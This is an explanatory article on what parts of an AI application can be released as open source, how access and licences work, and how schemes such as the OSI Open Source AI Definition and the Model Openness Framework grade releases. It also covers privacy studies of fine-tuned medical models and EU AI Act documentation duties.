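# Releasing AI applications as open source: what to publish, how to document access, and the safety debate

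## What an AI application consists of and which parts can be released

An AI application is software that relies on a trained model for some of its work. Examples include chatbots, translation tools, and programs that read X-rays or draft letters. Releasing one as open source means giving some or all of it to the public, so that people outside the organisation that built it can run, inspect, change and share it. Programmers have shared ordinary software this way for decades, and it is fairly obvious what to share because the source code, the text that programmers write and edit, determines what the program does.

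An AI application's behaviour depends on its code, the numbers its model learned in training, the training data, and the instructions and filters an operator adds afterwards. No single part is equivalent to the source code of ordinary software, and a developer can publish some parts and withhold the rest. People therefore call very different releases "open source", and two people arguing about whether openness is safe may have different parts in mind.

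### The application and the model inside it

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a program gradually changes those values until the function's output on the training data is close to what the developers want. The final values are called the weights. A language model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it provides the log-in page, the link to a database and the record of past conversations.

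European law also distinguishes models from systems. Under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, models are essential components of AI systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. The European Commission similarly considers AI agents to be systems in typical cases, because they usually have an interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the distinction has legal consequences because regulators seek to give model providers and system providers different duties.

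In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) describe an AI system as a stack. Chips, drivers and other infrastructure are at the bottom, the model is in the middle, and the product is on top, with its interface, standing instructions, output settings and usage logs. The researchers insist on separating open models from open systems, because a system can add safeguards that the model lacks and can also introduce new risks.

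### What each part lets a stranger do

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) listed the components of a model and asked what an outsider could do with each one. The same question is also useful for the rest of the application.

Application code is the software around the model: the interface, data connections, filters and logging. Anyone who has it can see how the program handles what users type, look for bugs and adapt it to another purpose. To run it, they must still supply a model, either by downloading one or by using one that a provider runs on its own computers (hosted access). Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Release* that code that depends on one organisation's internal libraries largely cannot be run elsewhere.

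Prompts here are the standing instructions, written in ordinary text, that the application sends to the model along with the user's words. Anyone who has them can check what the operator asked for and try the same wording on another model, but cannot tell from the text alone how the original model responds to it.

A service guardrail is a filter or monitor that the provider runs outside the model, such as a second program that screens requests. Outsiders who have its code can test what it blocks and run a copy themselves. Publishing the code does not protect other people's copies of the model, because each operator decides whether to switch the guardrail on. Even a filter included in the code that runs the model is easy to remove. Seger and colleagues report that a trivial edit removed the one in the image generator Stable Diffusion, because the filter had not changed the model itself. A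 built-in safeguard is a protective behaviour or missing capability that results from the model's training. It is released with the weights, although further training may weaken it.

Connected data is the documents or records that the application looks up while it runs. One reason to include it, according to *Generative AI* (2023), is that a model's training stops at some date and the model retains only part of what it saw before then. Anyone who has the connected data can read it without using AI. Without the data, outsiders can still run the rest of the application, but the answers will lack whatever the lookup would have supplied.

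The core parts of an AI application are the architecture, the running code and the weights. The architecture is the code that specifies the model's layers and how they connect. Published alone, it helps others design similar models. The running code, or inference code, puts an input through the model and returns the output. The weights are a file of numbers that is useless without the architecture. Together, the weights and architecture let anyone run the model or fine-tune it (train it further to change its behaviour) for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. The running code is the easiest of the three to replace, because a competent programmer or a language model can write a new version, which need not match the original. A developer who publishes the weights and architecture has therefore in practice published a working model, usually called an open-weight model, even if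 everything else stays private.

The weights do not show how they were produced. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose developers published the weights and training methods but not the training data. Users can alter such a model freely, but they cannot rebuild it or find out which documents it was trained on.

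Researchers need the training code and the training data to study how a model was made and to train it again. The code shows how the developers prepared the data and adjusted the weights, and its settings spare others an expensive search for good ones. The data lets researchers look for bias, private information or copyrighted text. With both, and enough computing power, a team can retrain the model without some of the original data. Retraining matters because, as Basdevant and colleagues note, there seems to be no trivial way to delete information from a finished model without it. But training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

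Even then the copy may differ from the original. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, acknowledges in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that a model's own creators have trouble repeating a training run reliably. Seger and colleagues list "tacit knowledge", the know-how that stays in engineers' heads, as a separate component. People disagree about how much the data matters to someone who only wants to change a model. Volunteers who worked with the Initiative ranked the code for training and data processing above the data, and the Initiative's formal definition of Open Source AI accepts a detailed description in place of data that the developer cannot lawfully share.

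Test data are the examples the developers used to measure the model's performance. To repeat the measurement, an outsider needs these data, the exact text of the test prompts, and either the weights or hosted access to the model. Basdevant and colleagues warn that spacing, punctuation and capital letters in a prompt can noticeably shift a language model's score.

The last part is the written description of the algorithm, usually a technical report or research paper. Under *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for classifying releases, such a report should explain how a model performs and what it is for, but need not give enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. An expert team with its own data and computers could build something similar from a good description, but could not confirm that the description matches the model people are using.

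### Forms of access

A developer chooses which parts to release and how much access outsiders get to the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the access options from closed to open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives a more detailed version with examples.

When a model is fully closed, nobody outside the company can use it, as with Google's Flamingo. The next most closed option is hosted use, where people use the model through a website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney, or send requests from their own programs through a programming interface, as with Anthropic's Claude 4. The provider can see requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Users can see only their inputs and the model's outputs.

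With hosted fine-tuning, the customer sends training examples and the provider trains the model further on its own computers, so the altered weights never leave the provider. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines, which runs one such service called Tinker, places hosted fine-tuning between hosted use and open weights. The company accepts that customers who can fine-tune a model can misuse it more seriously than customers who can only query it. But the provider can still monitor them, keep its guardrails in place and withdraw access.

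Under download on approval, the developer vets applicants and gives those it approves a copy of the weights. Solaiman considers this an unreliable technical barrier because researchers share copies with one another and the developer cannot track them all, though it does keep some people out. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way in 2023, giving the weights to researchers case by case. A week later, someone had leaked them online.

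Anyone can download Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1 for free without being vetted, but not everyone can run them. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that the largest Llama 3.1 model, even when compressed, needed at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, excluding the cost of servers. By contrast, a small model derived from DeepSeek R1 ran on a personal computer. The most open option is a fully open release, which includes the training data and training code. The research collective EleutherAI released its GPT-J model this way. A developer may also open access in steps and review the evidence before each one, which is called staged release.

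### What a licence does

People can sometimes download a file without having permission to use it however they like. For example, the BigScience research community made the weights, data and code of its multilingual model BLOOM available for download, but under terms that restrict what people may do with them.

In a licence, the rights holder states what others may do with a work and on what conditions. Permissive licences, such as the widely used MIT and Apache 2.0, set few conditions. They let anyone inspect, change and redistribute code, including for profit, as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence terms. Other licences exclude certain uses or users. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred commercial use by developers with more than 700 million monthly users, and barred everyone from training other language models on Llama 2's output. The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) list forbidden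 uses. *The Model Openness Framework* does not count licences with either kind of restriction as open source, and calls code that people can read under such restrictions "source available" instead.

Use restrictions are enforced through the courts, not by anything in the downloaded file. Seger and colleagues doubt that developers can detect most breaches, or that someone intent on serious harm would worry about committing one. A company with a legal department would worry, so the restrictions probably affect commercial use far more than malicious use.

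Software licences are also a poor fit for weights. *The Model Openness Framework* argues that weights are data and recommends an open data licence for them. It calls the current practice of releasing them under MIT or Apache licences an untested legal grey area. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers weights. A developer who wants to avoid doubt has to state the terms for each part separately.

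### Why nobody can take published weights back

Weights are fairly portable files. Seger and colleagues put the largest Llama 2 model at about 129 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Once strangers have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users. But a determined person will find another site or a private copy. With a hosted model, the provider makes a correction on its own machines and every user gets it.

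Nobody can recall published code either, but corrections to code spread better than corrections to a model. A programmer who finds a security hole can usually patch it, automatic updates deliver the patch, and users want it because the hole endangers them. Seger and colleagues argue that safety updates to a model often remove something the earlier version would do, so people who valued that ability have a reason to keep the old file.

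The difference is a matter of degree. According to the same paper, developers who build on ordinary open source software usually fail to install patches. When an organisation hasn't heard of an update, old code and old weights present much the same problem.

### An invented example: the hospital's letter-drafting assistant

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant that drafts letters to patients' family doctors. Its programmers download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on past patient letters. When a doctor asks for a draft, the application looks up the patient's record, the model writes the letter, and a filter checks that no other patient's name appears in it. The doctor then corrects and signs the letter. If a second hospital asks for a copy of the application, the first has to decide whether to share each part.

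| Part | Likely choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Publish | Others can adapt it and check how it treats records; passwords and server addresses must come out first |
| Prompts | Publish after a check | They show what the hospital told the model to do, but may quote a real letter |
| Service guardrail (the name filter) | Publish | Others can test it, though each hospital must run its own copy |
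| Connected data (patient records) | Withhold | Medical confidentiality |
| Architecture, running code and original weights | Point to the source | They are already public, under the original developer's licence |
| Fine-tuned weights | Withhold, at least at first | They may reveal passages from the letters |
| Training code | Publish | Another hospital can fine-tune on its own letters |
| Training data (past letters) | Withhold, but describe | The description lets another hospital assemble a matching set |
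| Test data | Publish invented letters only | Outsiders can repeat the test without seeing a real patient's file |
| Written description | Publish | It explains the method and contains no patient data |

The least obvious entry is the fine-tuned weights. A model can reproduce passages from its training text, even though its weights do not store the letters as documents. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a downloadable model, Qwen3.5-9B, further on 378,035 notes from American family practices, then simulated intruders who knew different amounts about a patient. An intruder with only public facts such as age, sex and occupation got almost no copied text and guessed diagnoses no better than chance. When the intruder had the details in an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, date of visit, doctor and practice),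 95.9% of the generated notes included passages copied from training notes. The output also separated patients with an abortion in their records from those without at a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For HIV the score was 0.82.

These figures come from a bad case, because the notes still included patients' names and the researchers had selected patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. Also, 36% of the matching text was template wording useless to an intruder.

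Results from a Munich university hospital are more mixed. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. They gave each model the words leading up to a person's name, plus the name's first letter, and counted correct completions. Fine-tuning raised the count from 25 to 91 for the smallest Llama model but lowered it from 83 to 48 for one eight times larger. The untuned models had presumably never seen the summaries, so some of the correct completions must be guesses at common names. Deleting the most frequent names from the summaries would not be enough to prevent the leakage, because frequency explained less than a quarter of the variation in what the attack recovered. Differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training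 to limit the influence of any single record, cut one measure of leakage by over 60%, but it made training unstable.

In Munich, the names occurred only in the text that the models read, never in the plans they learned to write. The invented hospital's model learns to write whole letters, including names unless someone removes them first, so in that respect it is more like the American case. Publishing only an adapter, the small file of changes that some fine-tuning methods produce, would not avoid the problem, since the Munich models were fine-tuned through such adapters. Both teams worked by sending prompts and reading the output, which an outsider with hosted access could also do. With a hosted version, the hospital could at least limit who logs in, record their requests and switch it off.

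## How "open source" is defined and graded for AI

The hospital in the last example would publish its code and withhold its fine-tuned weights. Whether it could call the result open source depends on whose rules it follows. Some rules give a yes-or-no answer, while others place a release on a scale. They also differ in whether they look mainly at which parts people can download or at what the licence lets people do with them.

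### The Open Source AI Definition

Yes-or-no rules for deciding what counts as open source come from ordinary software. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) traces them to the free software movement of the 1980s, which wanted everyone to be free to run, study, modify and share programs. The Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, kept those freedoms but distanced itself from the movement's politics, which had put companies off.

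The Open Source Initiative's definition for software requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. The Initiative admits that nobody had a clear idea of what that form was for AI. It began a public consultation in 2022 and released the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024. Its website still carried version 1.0 in July 2026.

As the Open Source Initiative defines it, an Open Source AI system gives everyone four freedoms:

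- to use it for any purpose without asking permission
- to study how it works and inspect its components
- to modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- to share it, modified or not, for any purpose

People can't exercise these freedoms without the right materials, so the developer must also provide three things:

- **Data information.** This is a description of the training data detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It covers all the data, including any that the developer cannot share, and explains where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It also lists the publicly available data and the data that third parties supply, sometimes for a fee, with directions for obtaining each.
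- **Code.** The developer publishes the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under a licence that the Initiative has approved.
- **Parameters.** The developer publishes the weights and any other configuration settings on terms that the Initiative has approved. Copies of the weights saved during training are an example of what this might include.

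The licence can require people who share a modified version to keep the same terms. It cannot prohibit particular uses, even harmful ones, and the Initiative treats safety as a separate discussion. The same requirements apply to a model or weights released alone, so "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and the code used to produce them. Most open-weight models therefore do not qualify, however permissive their licences.

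The hospital's assistant would fail because the hospital withholds the fine-tuned weights. Publishing them might not be enough. If the original model was released without information about its training data, the hospital could describe the letters it used for fine-tuning but not the text the original model was trained on.

During the consultation, volunteers tested existing models against the Definition. Five passed, including Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM and two others would probably have passed with different licences. The Initiative calls these results a learning exercise. It reviews legal terms but does not certify individual AI systems, so developers who use the label are assessing their own systems.

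### The dispute over training data

The most contested part of the Definition lets developers describe some training data instead of releasing it. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* says a draft of the section on what people need to modify a system had already "generated a heated debate".

In its answers to common questions, the Open Source Initiative sorts data into four classes and lets developers keep only one of them private. Developers must share *open* data, which anyone may copy and pass on. They must say where to find *public* data, which people can inspect for as long as it stays online, and *obtainable* data, which people can get from a third party, perhaps for a fee. They may keep *unshareable* data, such as patient records, private, but they must describe it in detail. The Definition itself is looser about open data, asking only for a list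 of publicly available data and where to get it.

The Initiative's main reason is that a developer may have the legal right to train on a text but not to share it. According to All Things Open, the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining work this way for copyrighted material. Privacy law restricts the sharing of medical records, and the rules that protect much Indigenous knowledge don't fit open licences. What counts as public domain also varies between countries, so a text that is free to use in the developer's country may not be free to use in another. The Initiative argues that if the Definition required developers to release all their training data, Open Source AI would shrink to a tiny niche, while proprietary developers would continue to train on data they can't share.

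Critics reply that a description of the training data is no substitute for the data itself. Barker (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition is not fit for purpose*, argues that the Definition cannot achieve its own goals without the complete training data, and that it may reduce respect for the older software definition. Other opponents say that people need all the data to reproduce a system or check it fully. ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* reports separate objections to the "obtainable" and "unshareable" classes. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that rates models, also holds that open source generative AI must include full access to the sources of its training data.

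Free-software organizations have been either stricter than the Initiative or less certain. The Free Software Foundation, quoted in OSPO Alliance (2025), would call a whole application "nonfree" if it were trained on personal medical data, but thinks using it "could be ethically excusable". Under the Initiative's Definition, the same application could count as open source if its developer described the records in detail and published the other required parts. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy did not yet know whether respecting users' rights requires publicly available training sets, and expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

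Some critics find the Definition too strict. The same OSPO Alliance presentation includes the complaint that none of the top commercial releases meet it. People have made thousands of new versions of Llama without its training or data-processing code, so the critics see no reason to require every developer to publish such code.

The Llama example is good evidence about modification, and it weakens the case for requiring the data as much as the Initiative's case for requiring the training code. But the Definition also includes the freedom to study a system, and a description of the data isn't enough for that. An auditor who reads that a model learned from discharge summaries knows what kind of text went in, but can't check whether a particular patient's record was included. However, publishing the data would often be illegal in the cases where such a check matters most.

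The "substantially equivalent system" standard is also hard to apply. The Initiative expects a second hospital to assemble a matching dataset from its own patients, which would produce a somewhat different model, but it does not specify how different the model may be.

### The Model Openness Framework

OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* defends the yes-or-no approach. It argues that open source has always had a clear boundary, and that blurring it would disrupt the cycle in which people build on one another's work. But a yes-or-no answer does not help someone choose between two models that both fail. *The Model Openness Framework* keeps a strict rule about licences and adds three classes based on how much the developer has released.

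The framework separates completeness (which of 17 possible parts are available) from openness (whether each part has a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely). The word "open" is often used for both. Each class includes everything in the one below it.

| Class | Parts it adds | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card, data card, sample outputs (optional) | Use, change and redistribute the model, but not reproduce it |
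| II, Open Tooling | Code for training and validation, running code, test code, test data, supporting libraries and tools | Check the developer's claims and find faults |
| I, Open Science | Research paper, datasets, data-processing code, weights saved during training, other metadata (optional) | Examine how the model developed from start to finish |

A model card is a short document about a model's uses, tests and risks, and a data card does the same for a dataset.

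To classify a release, a developer lists everything it has published, matches the list to the 17 parts, and crosses out any part without an acceptable licence. The release gets the highest class for which all the required parts remain. If the training code has a restrictive licence, a release that would otherwise be Class II drops to Class III. If the weights have a restrictive licence, the release gets no class, even if the developer has published everything else.

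Code needs a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, and documents need an open content licence. Datasets in Class I can have any licence or none, so an outsider may be able to inspect a Class I model's training data without having the right to reuse it.

Developers classify their own releases, with an online tool to help, and the framework relies on other people to dispute false claims. This makes it cheap to run, but its reliability depends on how well people check those claims.

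The classes don't match the Open Source AI Definition exactly. The Definition requires the data-processing code, which the framework requires only for Class I, so a Class II release could fail the Definition because its developer withheld that code. A release could also satisfy the Definition but miss Class III because it lacks a model card or test results, which the framework requires for every class and the Definition doesn't require.

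### Scales of access and scores for each component

Solaiman's gradient, which the previous section used to describe forms of access, has six levels, with downloadable models just below fully open ones. It is meant to help with release decisions, where more openness raises the risk of misuse but lowers the risk of concentrating power in a few companies. The gradient is less sensitive to licence terms because it measures how people access a system. *The Model Openness Framework* points out that the gradient counts both BLOOM and GPT-J as open, whereas the framework excludes BLOOM because of its licence.

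A different approach scores each component separately. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse developed such a method, and the European Open Source AI Index builds on their work and on Solaiman's. The index treats openness as a matter of degree and a composite of many parts. Its entry for a model covers availability, documentation and access, with separate judgements on items such as training code, the datasheet and the licence.

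The European Open Source AI Index also separates the base model from the model that people use. Developers usually train a base model on a very large collection of text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions or reason through problems. The Index checks the data and weights for each stage, so it shows when a developer has documented only the second.

A profile like this is more informative than a class, but somebody still has to decide how much each part matters. The company Artificial Analysis gives each component between 0 and 3 points and combines the results into one score. Its *Openness Index Methodology* averages the points for the data used in the two stages of training. A model with no points for the first stage and full points for the second would get 1.5, the same as one with partial disclosure of both. Those two releases would be very different for someone looking for copyrighted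 books in the first-stage data. *The Model Openness Framework* uses classes instead of calculated totals so that developers can see which essential parts to publish next.

The European Open Source AI Index also has a selection effect, because one reason it includes a model is that the provider calls it open. It lists Lumo, an assistant from the company Proton, for that reason, although it found nothing about Lumo open. The index is useful for checking claims, but its entries are not a fair sample of all AI models. Its publishers also campaign for open data. The index criticised Mistral Large 3, which came with weights but no data, arguing that Europe "does not need more open-weight models". Readers who mainly want to run a model may reasonably weigh its components differently than the index does.

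### Three releases under five schemes

Three models from 2025, Ai2's OLMo 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4, show how much the choice of scheme matters. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry, for a version released in December 2025, records an Apache 2.0 licence and published training data for the base model. According to VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*, users can also see the weights saved during training. gpt-oss-120b has a similarly permissive licence but scores 0 for disclosure of its first-stage training data in Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0*. Llama 4 is free to download under Meta's own licence, which requires attribution.

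The table applies each scheme's rules to these releases. Only the licence scores in the last row are published ratings.

| Scheme | OLMo 3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition | Probably passes | Fails: no adequate data information | Fails: restrictive licence |
| Model Openness Framework | Probably Class I | Class III at most | No class |
| Solaiman's gradient | Fully open | Downloadable | Downloadable |
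| European index's method | High on data, weights and licence | High on weights and licence, low on data | High on weights, low on most other parts |
| Artificial Analysis, licence score | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The schemes give consistent results for OLMo 3, and Artificial Analysis (2025) also ranked the OLMo family first, with a score of 89, when it launched its index. The schemes differ on whether there is a meaningful difference between OpenAI's model and Meta's. Both models fail the Definition and count as downloadable on the gradient, but OpenAI's may earn a class under the framework and Meta's cannot. The licence is a practical difference for a company that wants to put a model in a product, and the framework and the licence scores show it best. The two releases are about equally unhelpful to a researcher who wants to know what data a model was trained on.

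The "at most" in OpenAI's column reflects a problem with the framework. Class III, called "Open Model", requires a data card with key facts about the training data, so a strict reader would probably deny gpt-oss-120b that label. But DeepSeek R1 received it in January 2025 although, as Smith and colleagues note, its developers did not disclose the training data. The European Open Source AI Index, by contrast, describes DeepSeek as "at best" an open-weight model. Both labels describe a release with public weights and undisclosed training data, and a buyer who saw only one could easily get the wrong impression.

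The schemes disagree even more about BLOOM. It gets no class under the framework and would probably pass the Definition if its licence changed, while the European index lists BLOOMZ, a model built on BLOOM, among its first few entries. BLOOM's developers published a great deal but restricted some uses, so it does much worse under a scheme that starts with the licence than under one that adds up components.

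### What openness is supposed to achieve

To find the source of such disagreements, Paris and colleagues studied what "open" means in other fields. They collected 224,123 records of academic articles with "open" or "openness" in the title, used software to group them into 80 topics, and picked out 98 concepts, from open access publishing to open surgery. They gathered at least five formal definitions of each concept and sorted the ideas by hand.

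Paris and colleagues studied how English-language scholars use the word "openness" and found three themes: interaction between inside and outside, freedom, and inclusiveness. They also found three kinds of definition, which are more useful for AI. Some definitions list properties of the open thing, such as a modular design. Others list actions it allows, such as inspecting or changing it. The rest name effects that people hope for, such as transparency or democracy. The study cannot show which use is right for AI, and other researchers might have sorted the concepts differently.

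The Open Source AI Definition starts from what people can do with a system, so it lists four freedoms, while Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's method checks the properties of a release. Neither measures whether a release makes anyone more independent or better informed.

Paris and Rismani (2025) examine that gap in *When Openness Fails*. They use "failures of openness" for cases in which a release has the right properties but people cannot do what it was meant to allow, or can do it but don't get the benefit. For example, a licence may permit anyone to modify a model, but hardly anyone can afford the computers to do so, and the developer has no control over chip prices.

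In their main example, which is hypothetical, an organisation trains a language model for a minority community's dialect and publishes the weights, code, data and documentation under permissive terms. It hopes local schools and programmers will adapt the model and rely less on outsiders. This release would rate highly under every scheme described above, but the plan could still go wrong. The speakers may not know that "open source" means they can download and change the model, or the discussions that would help them may never take place in their dialect. A third party may own the training data and close later versions. Local institutions may adapt the model at first but lack the staff to maintain it without the original developer.

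Paris and Rismani take this approach from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how people, machines and organisations interact. They advise developers to name the intended users before a release and to keep checking afterwards whether those users can do what the developer promised. These are sensible things to check, but an invented case can't show how often such failures happen. The licence and the components also still matter, because the dialect speakers could not adapt the model at all without the weights.

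### What developers, officials and users want from the label

Studies from 2026 that asked people directly found no agreed meaning. For *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 experts and surveyed 37 on behalf of the United Nations University and the Asian Development Bank. A digital public good is software, data, content or an AI system that meets a UN-backed standard for openness, privacy and social benefit. Nine interviewees wanted a separate definition for AI, four opposed one, and seven preferred to adapt the existing one.

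One technical developer argued on practical grounds for keeping the traditional licence rules. If a licence adds even a mild condition, such as "don't break the law", a user in another country must ask the owner which law it means, and the developer said open source works because users never need to ask. Another developer preferred to open a system in stages, starting with papers and hosted access and releasing the weights once people understood the risks better. These positions are hard to combine in one label because the first developer cares about permission and the second about timing.

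The survey respondents gave "freely accessible" the highest average rating, 4.70 out of 5, and "free of charge" the lowest, 4.03. Respondents from countries less prepared to adopt AI cared more about cost. People who rated "open-source" as more important also tended to rate public benefit as less important, but a correlation among 37 people is weak evidence. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend using *The Model Openness Framework* as a common vocabulary for describing releases rather than as a pass-or-fail test. An earlier expert group had instead recommended simply checking model releases against the Open Source AI Definition. By 2025, the alliance that runs the standard had not identified any AI system that fully met it.

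Participants in a workshop run by Smith and colleagues disagreed about whether openness is good in itself. Seventy-five people registered, more than half of them academics and most based in the United States. Participants worked in small groups on what they wanted from AI in ten years, and the organisers chose not to push for consensus. One group's proposals included both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Other proposals were to give legal protection to developers who release open models and to make developers liable for foreseeable harm.

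Participants also disagreed about whether to publish more models or to help more people use the ones that already exist. The researchers identified most of these tensions afterwards by comparing proposals that could not easily coexist, so the results show the range of views but not how common each one is. The researchers warn that companies can exploit the lack of agreement, because there is a respectable argument for almost any degree of openness.

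People who run models themselves seem less troubled by the label. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum about running language models on one's own computer. Members knew that many "open" releases lacked training data or code, or had restrictive licences, and they argued about it, but they cared more about whether a model was useful and under their own control. These users are unusually well informed, so their relaxed attitude is poor evidence that the label doesn't mislead others. It does show why a model that fails the Definition can still attract a large community that builds on it.

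## What release documentation should specify

Someone who chooses a release for its label still needs to know which files it contains, which ones the developer left out and what terms apply to each. Developers usually put these facts in documents that accompany the release. Researchers have designed several formats for such documents. Under medical guidelines, authors should state how readers can get an AI tool's code, and European law has required documentation from the developers of large models since August 2025. These formats and rules mostly address concerns other than access, such as fairness or copyright, so each leaves gaps.

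### Model cards and datasheets

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages with nine headings. The first heading covers who built the model, its version, date and licence, and where to send questions. Others cover intended uses, test data, training data, results and caveats. The model card was mainly meant to show whether a model works worse for some people than for others, so the paper recommended reporting results separately for different groups.

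A model card has space for one licence but no entry for which components people can download. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a developer with proprietary training data might give only basic facts about it. Even a complete card may therefore leave readers unsure whether the training code is private or published on another page. Hugging Face lets developers add searchable tags to a card for the licence, datasets and base model, but the tags are optional.

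*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) describes the equivalent for data, a datasheet modelled on those that accompany electronic components. The questions range from why someone made the dataset to who will maintain it. Several are about access: how people can get the data, under what licence, whether a third party restricts its use, and whether old versions will stay available. A developer can also complete a datasheet for data it keeps private, as the hospital could for its letters. A thorough one would provide much of the data information that the Open Source AI Definition requires. But the answers are free text, so datasheets are hard to compare.

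Neither format covers the application around the model. Some companies publish a "system card" for a whole product, including its filters, but no common standard specifies what a system card must contain.

### Component lists that software can read

Companies that use hundreds of pieces of software can't read a card for each one, so many keep a machine-readable inventory instead, often in SPDX, a standard format from the Linux Foundation. Each entry has a name, version, supplier and licence. It can also include a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file it was calculated from.

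Version 3 of SPDX, released in 2024, added one profile for AI models and another for datasets. A model's entry must include its version, supplier, release date and download location. It can also cover how the developer trained the model, its known limitations, energy use and safety risk assessment. Links between entries record which datasets a developer used to train or test a model and which earlier model it came from. If someone finds a fault in a base model, a program can follow the links to every listed product that depends on it.

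The dataset profile has an availability field with five possible values: direct download, download after accepting terms, access after registration, queries that return part of the data, and a script that collects the data again from the web. No other field in these formats comes as close to a standard vocabulary for access. But the field has no option for data that the developer withholds, and the AI profile has no similar field for weights. An inventory also depends on the developer to enter accurate information. A hash can confirm that two people have the same file, but not the developer's account of how the file was made.

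### Medical reporting guidelines

CONSORT-AI (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items about AI to the checklist that medical journals ask authors to follow when they report randomised trials. Authors must state which version of the algorithm they tested and explain how people used its output. They must also state whether and how others can access the AI tool or its code, including any restrictions on reuse.

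CONSORT-AI requires authors to disclose whether their code is available but doesn't require them to release it, so "The code is not available" is an acceptable answer. It also covers the tool and its code in a single item. An author who writes that the code is available may mean the statistical scripts, the application, or everything needed to run the model, and a reader would have to check the files to find out.

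MI-CLAIM, a checklist by Norgeot, Quer and colleagues (2020) for studies of clinical AI models, has four tiers of code sharing:

| Tier | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Share the complete code |
| 2 | Let a third party evaluate the code and share the results |
| 3 | Release a program that others can run on their own data without seeing how it works |
| 4 | Share nothing |

A 2025 version, MI-CLAIM-GEN, adapts the checklist to generative models.

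The middle tiers are useful because they let outsiders check a model without it being published. The hospital can't safely publish its fine-tuned weights, but it could invite an outside team to test them on the hospital's computers and then publish the results. The original tiers fit ordinary programs better than language models, though. The hospital could claim Tier 1 by sharing all its code while withholding the weights, which determine most of what the assistant writes.

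### The documents that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much computation. The rules apply to the provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. When a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository.

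| Duty | What it covers | Who gets the information | Free and open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use | The EU's AI Office, on request | Exempt |
| Information for downstream developers | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the training data | Companies that build the model into their products | Exempt |
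| Copyright policy | How the provider identifies and respects rights holders' refusals to let others use their work | No general duty to publish | Still required |
| Training summary | A "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training | The public | Still required |
| EU representative | A contact for providers based outside the EU | The authorities | Exempt |

The training summary is the only document in the table that every provider must publish. A company with a closed model may give the AI Office a long technical file that researchers and customers never see. The Act therefore informs regulators and business customers much more than it informs the public.

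### Who qualifies for the open-source exemption

The exemption applies to models released under a "free and open-source licence" whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. The European Commission (2025) published its interpretation of these conditions in its guidelines on general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

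To qualify for the exemption, the provider must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. Llama 2's licence would fail for the last reason. The provider may verify users' identities for security, as long as it doesn't unfairly exclude people, for example because of their country of origin.

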